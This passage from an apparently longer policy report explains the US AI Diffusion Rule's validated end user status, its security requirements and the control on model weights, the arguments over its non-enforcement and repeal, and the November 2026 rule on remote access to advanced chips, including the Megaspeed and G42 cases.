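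The regulation is inconsistent about whether a company could win this status without its government's help. The section on applications states only that Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government first. The attached guidelines make a company eligible only if its government has an arrangement with the United States, and allow BIS to revoke the status if either government withdraws. On the stricter reading, G42 could not have qualified without such an arrangement, however good its security was.

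### Universal validated end users

Companies with their headquarters in Tier 1 had a better option. As a "universal" validated end user, a company could build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 on a single approval, and BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. The company had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site, and 60 days' notice before moving them between countries. BIS also limited how it could distribute its computing power, counting everything that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

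- It could place no more than 25 per cent of the total outside Tier 1.
- It could place no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside Tier 1.
- If it was American, it had to keep at least half in the United States.

Take an American cloud company that owns one million H100-equivalents worldwide. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in Tier 1 including the United States. It can place up to 250,000 in Tier 2, but because of the limit for each country it needs at least four countries to use all of that. In the UAE it can place:

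7% × 1,000,000 = 70,000 H100-equivalents

That is 40 per cent more than the default cap for the whole country, and none of these chips would have counted towards that cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips. The company's limit would also have risen with its total computing power. If it had doubled that total to two million chips, it could have had 140,000 in the UAE without asking for a higher limit.

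### Security requirements

Both kinds of validated end user had to meet security requirements, some of which concerned the company itself. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries could have no ties, including joint research, to the foreign military and intelligence bodies covered by BIS's existing controls. They also had to follow American restrictions on investing in sensitive Chinese technology, even if they were not American. Because this applied to parents too, G42 could not have met the test simply by passing its Chinese investments to its owner, Royal Group. Applicants had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Tier 3 companies, or on equipment that the Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk, such as Huawei's. G42 was already removing its Huawei hardware, but the rule would have required it to prove this to BIS as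 well as to its business partner.

A data centre's cybersecurity had to meet a standard consistent with "FedRAMP High", which the US government uses for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Operators had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights out within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions. Copying out one terabyte of weights in six months requires a speed of about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

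The physical requirements included windowless server rooms and either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators also needed a way to detect tampering and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. They had to track chips in transit, report thefts and losses within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way BIS could verify.

Staff with unescorted access needed vetting. BIS wanted operators to exclude anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service, or for a blacklisted organisation. People who had worked for other Tier 3 companies could be hired after further checks. This was less strict than the reported terms of Microsoft's first licence for the UAE, which barred current employees of any organisation headquartered in an embargoed country.

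National validated end users also had to give BIS a list of their current and potential customers when they applied, and an updated customer list twice a year. They had to explain how they would prove that their chips remained in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips answered a signal from a secure server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This test could have revealed that a shipment had been diverted from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen without an inspector visiting.

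The limits on remote access were narrower. A validated end user needed permission from BIS to train a controlled model in a Tier 2 country, or to rent out computing power to a company from outside Tier 1 for that purpose. This requirement applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS expressly allowed operators to rent out chips for running finished models, as long as BIS did not restrict the same service in the United States. Operators still had to prevent uses such as Chinese military work, unlawful surveillance and abusive collection of genetic data. G42's police surveillance and genome-sequencing businesses would have raised questions about the last two.

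BIS could inspect records and sites and revoke a company's status in one country or worldwide. These requirements came with validated status and did not apply to buyers who used the small-order exception.

### The control on model weights

BIS added the first American export control on model weights because stolen weights, unlike a stolen chip, can be copied without limit. The control covered closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS described models of that size as the next generation.

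The regulation shows how to count the operations. For a simple network with N weights, each piece of training data requires about 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how to correct the weights. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes:

2ND + 4ND = 6ND operations

By this formula, a model with one trillion weights would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data. A developer might try to stay below the threshold by using a large model to generate training material for a smaller one. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished material from one such model, BIS counted the operations that produced the material. If that model was closed, BIS also counted the operations used to train it.

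Exporting controlled model weights to any country required a licence, with a presumption of denial for recipients from outside Tier 1. But companies from Tier 1 could hold the weights without a licence, even in a Tier 2 country, if the facility met the cyber, physical and personnel security standards. The control also covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips. BIS warned American cloud companies to be suspicious of customers from outside Tier 1 who wanted to train such a model in the United States, since those customers might then send the weights home.

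BIS exempted published model weights, reasoning that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published one, because nobody would need to steal them. A company could train a published model further and keep the result private, up to a limit on additional operations. The rule's introduction sets this limit at 2 × 10^25, but the control list sets it at 2.5 × 10^25. In both, the limit is instead 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training if that is higher.

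### Microsoft and G42 under the rule

Eligibility for universal validated end user status depended on where a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. Microsoft could therefore have applied, but G42 could not, even though Microsoft owned a minority stake in it. Microsoft had chips equivalent to about 6,800 H100s in the UAE under its Biden-era licences, which would have been within the 7 per cent limit if it owned at least 97,000 worldwide.

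G42 would have had to choose between small orders, a share of the country cap and national status. With national status it could have had 100,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE by the end of 2025, more than the 70,000 open to the American company in the example. The rule made Emirati companies' access to chips depend on closer vetting, probably on an agreement between the two governments, and on a schedule that BIS controlled. It also restricted how they could use the chips. Microsoft could have stored the most advanced closed models in a secure data centre in Abu Dhabi, but G42 could not have stored them in its own. Neither could have trained such a model there without permission.

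Microsoft's main data-centre developer in the UAE was Khazna, a G42 subsidiary part-owned by e&. BIS expected the owner of the chips to apply for universal status, but an owner that could not vouch for every requirement had to name the other companies involved and supply signed certificates from them. If another company operated the chips, that company needed universal status too. Microsoft would therefore have had to keep control of the machines, even in a building that Khazna owned.

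If G42 had not obtained national status, the country cap would have limited it to much less computing power than it later received. The 35,000 GB300s authorised in November 2025 equal about 88,000 H100s by 16-bit speed, more than the entire UAE's default cap for three years.

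## The arguments over the rule and its repeal, 2025–2026

The caps drew most of the opposition to the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of the dispute was about which parts of the rule to keep, because some critics accepted its security requirements and supporters also asked for changes. The rule's defenders included Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND. Most of the other participants sold chips, rented them out or wanted to buy them.

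| Party | Position in early 2025 | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gina Raimondo and Jake Sullivan, for the Biden administration | Issue the rule at once and let the next administration amend it | Political: it was their policy |
| Anthropic | Keep it, with a smaller licence-free allowance, more chips for countries that signed security agreements, and more money for enforcement | Competes with Chinese developers and needs large amounts of computing power |
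| Heim | Broadly favourable, but much would depend on implementation | No chips to sell |
| Microsoft | Keep the security standards and drop the caps | Builds data centres in Tier 2 countries |
| Nvidia | Abandon it | Sells most of the chips |
| Oracle | Opposed the rule as a whole | Was expanding its data centres in Malaysia |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Consult the industry before making so large a change | Represents American chipmakers |
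| European Commission | Unrestricted sales to every EU member | Represents the buyers |

### Diversion and remote access

Supporters argued that a cap limited how many chips could go missing in any one country, and that operators who wanted more would have to accept inspection. Before the rule, sellers needed no licence to ship an H100 to most buyers in Malaysia or Singapore. Nvidia's Ned Finkle replied in January 2025 that the rule would do nothing for American security and would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The claim about gaming computers was exaggerated, since BIS had exempted most sales of gaming chips. A better objection was that the rule capped chip exports to well over a hundred countries to catch smuggling through a few.

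The two sides also disagreed about how much smuggling there was. In April 2025 Anthropic cited cases of smugglers hiding chips in a false pregnancy bump and among live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these as tall tales. A year later Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and thirteen times the default country cap.

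Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first started with known allegations of diversion, discounted them for error and scaled them up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handled. The results were similar, but the known allegations add up to only about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that. One is Megaspeed, discussed below. In the other, American prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. According to Fortune (2026), Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Large-scale smuggling is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

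The caps would have done little to stop small shipments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 each, or roughly the price of ten H100s. Buyers in all three countries could have ordered ten H100s without a licence under the rule's small-order exception. Anthropic proposed lowering the exception's limit to address this weakness, but only a very low limit would have caught orders of ten chips.

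The supporters' case was weaker on remote access. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Diffusion Rule restricted rentals mainly for training the largest models. The caps would have left fewer chips abroad for Chinese companies to rent, but a Chinese developer could still have rented a cluster in a Tier 2 country to train a somewhat smaller model.

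### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within two years. Tom's Hardware traces it to 7Road International, a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state. According to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

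The gap of 50,000 chips is the main reason for suspicion, but it does not show where the chips went. Nvidia and Megaspeed have both said they found no evidence of diversion. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. C4ADS examined Megaspeed's ownership and concluded only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. In November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to count its chips.

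Singapore's police and customs service have been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations when it bought servers. The country's Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang* (2026) that the suspected offences are under Singapore's own law and that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A conviction there would not necessarily establish that anyone had broken American rules. The inquiry was still open on 24 November 2026, according to Wong's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

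By then the case had become a political scandal in the United States. The *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies believed a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was passing information to Beijing. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports about the relationship, and China denied trying to ensnare Huang (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. The allegation about passing information is not evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

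On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department did not say any diversion had taken place.

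If BIS had enforced the Diffusion Rule from May 2025, Megaspeed could have bought the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but would have had to submit to a review to buy more. This is good evidence for the supporters' view that BIS needed to see large purchases in countries with no licence requirement. But the rule would have come too late for many of the chips. The Associated Press found from Singapore company records that Megaspeed's assets had already reached almost $3 billion in 2024. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, the 2023 controls already required a licence for every advanced chip it bought, so better enforcement of the existing rules might have been enough.

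### Huawei as an alternative supplier

Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries, rather than let it move offshore as chip and battery manufacturing had. Critics expected customers whose chip purchases were limited by the rule to buy from China instead. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, predicted that American companies would lose most of the global chip market to Chinese competitors. Brad Smith of Microsoft compared the situation to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei had won customers across much of the world before Washington offered an alternative.

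Heim answered that Chinese companies could not yet make enough AI chips to supply other countries, which gave Washington limited time to set terms. The evidence from 2025 supports this. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. That is as many as four default country caps would have allowed, and Huawei's chips are less powerful than the H100.

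Huawei's known attempts to sell AI chips abroad were small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of its Ascend chips, but withdrew the remarks a day later. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a sale. If China was illegally importing several hundred thousand chips, as the smuggling estimates suggest, it was unlikely to have many to spare.

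None of this fully tests the critics' prediction. The government never enforced the caps, so no buyer had to go to Huawei because of them. BIS also discouraged such purchases. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned companies on the day it abandoned the rule that using certain Ascend chips could violate American export controls and lead to fines or imprisonment. Chinese production has probably grown since 2025, and a shortage in that year is weak evidence of what Huawei could have offered by 2027, the last year of the caps.

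### Security standards as the price of access

BIS had designed the caps partly to push data-centre operators into applying for validated status and meeting its security requirements. Foreign demand for American chips was so strong that operators would probably have accepted many of these requirements. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it was confident it could meet them.

Smith nevertheless asked the new administration in February to remove the caps. He argued that customers in Tier 2 countries would hesitate to build on American technology if they could not be sure of getting more computing power later. This objection is serious because even approved operators faced limits, and a company planning a data centre over ten years had no figures for them beyond 2027. Oracle objected more broadly that the system of tiers, certificates and reports was far too complicated, and BIS would indeed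 have needed many more staff to run it. Anthropic asked for more enforcement funding, in effect admitting that the existing budget was too small.

The system never operated, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The UAE's later agreements show that Washington could also obtain security promises through bilateral bargaining, without a worldwide cap. They also show that an administration can easily drop conditions that exist only in individual licences, as happened with the limits on Chinese customers in July 2026. Conditions written into a general regulation would have been harder to drop without public notice.

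### Partners in the second tier

The rule put ten members of the European Union in Tier 1 and the other seventeen, including Poland, in Tier 2. On the day it was released, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about limits on some member states, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division conflicted with the EU's single market. A Polish company could open a data centre in Germany as freely as a German company could, but only the German company could use the Tier 1 exception to fill it with American chips.

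Poland could have doubled its cap by giving security assurances, and American cloud companies could have built data centres there outside the cap. These routes would have given most smaller EU countries as much computing power as they were likely to need before 2028. But they did little to address the political complaint that Washington trusted Poland, a NATO ally, less than its neighbour.

The Trump administration later chose five countries for closer control, citing their risk of diversion. None is in the EU, but one is Singapore, so the new approach also burdens a close American partner.

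### A rule issued in the last week

BIS released the rule a week before Biden left office and invited comments only after it had taken effect. The Semiconductor Industry Association's president, John Neuffer, objected that the government was rushing out a major change without meaningful input from industry. Raimondo replied that the comment period was unusually long, at 120 days, and that the next administration might make changes. Comments were due by 15 May 2025, the same day companies had to begin complying, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

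Consulting first might have produced a better rule, though it would also have given buyers time to stockpile chips. The timing also weakened the rule politically, because the officials who had to carry it out had not helped write it and had no reason to defend it. The complaint about procedure applies equally to the Trump administration, which issued its own rule in November 2026 with immediate effect and then allowed only 60 days for comments.

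### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It called the Biden policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. Neither followed for a year and a half. The department sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, the administration relaxed its policy towards China itself. In January 2026 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s there, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of licences for certain chips.

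Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit each new rule to Congress before it can take effect and allows Congress to vote it down. The Commerce Department argued that it had only announced the first step towards a repeal. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, accepted this argument for the planned repeal, which was not yet final. But it held that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was final and counted as a rule, because it removed obligations from every company the Diffusion Rule covered.

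GAO supported its conclusion by citing the department's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". It also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The decision did not bring back the caps, since GAO cannot compel an agency to enforce a regulation. Pillsbury, a law firm, wrote that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying.

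The unfinished repeal caused a more practical problem with China. When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into a section that the new rule had rewritten. After the May 2025 announcement, companies asked BIS whether that requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). If it did not, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could have bought H100s freely. BIS answered in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement had been in force throughout. Crowell & Moring (2026) said the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

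### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force from 19 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the new rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the text, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

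The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement on which the tiers and caps depended, as well as several licence exceptions and the control on AI model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the exception for making and storing chips, and continued to apply its controls worldwide to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It also restored the 2023 licence requirements for countries on its national-security, missile and arms-embargo lists.

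BIS added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to these countries because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can still receive chips there without a licence if the seller reports the shipments. BIS warned that other countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the new rule sets no limit on how many chips a country can receive.

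The larger change concerns remote access. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

If an operator in Abu Dhabi plans to rent 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company, the seller needs a licence to supply the chips, because their total processing performance (TPP) is 15.8 million. If the operator finds its Chinese customer only after the chips arrive, the operator must apply for the licence. It cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between two buildings that are networked to operate as one. BIS decides applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

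This threshold is far stricter than the Diffusion Rule's limit on remote training. 760 H100s running at their peak 16-bit speed would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which the earlier rule required permission. The new control also covers running finished models, which the Biden administration had mostly not restricted.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about these earlier arrangements contestable. Operators made them when BIS's published position was that renting out computing power was not an export.

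The remote-access control applies to data centres anywhere in the world, so as written it covers G42's. It restores a limit on Chinese customers that had ended for G42 along with its licence conditions in July 2026, but it depends on sellers and operators finding out who ultimately owns the companies that rent their chips.
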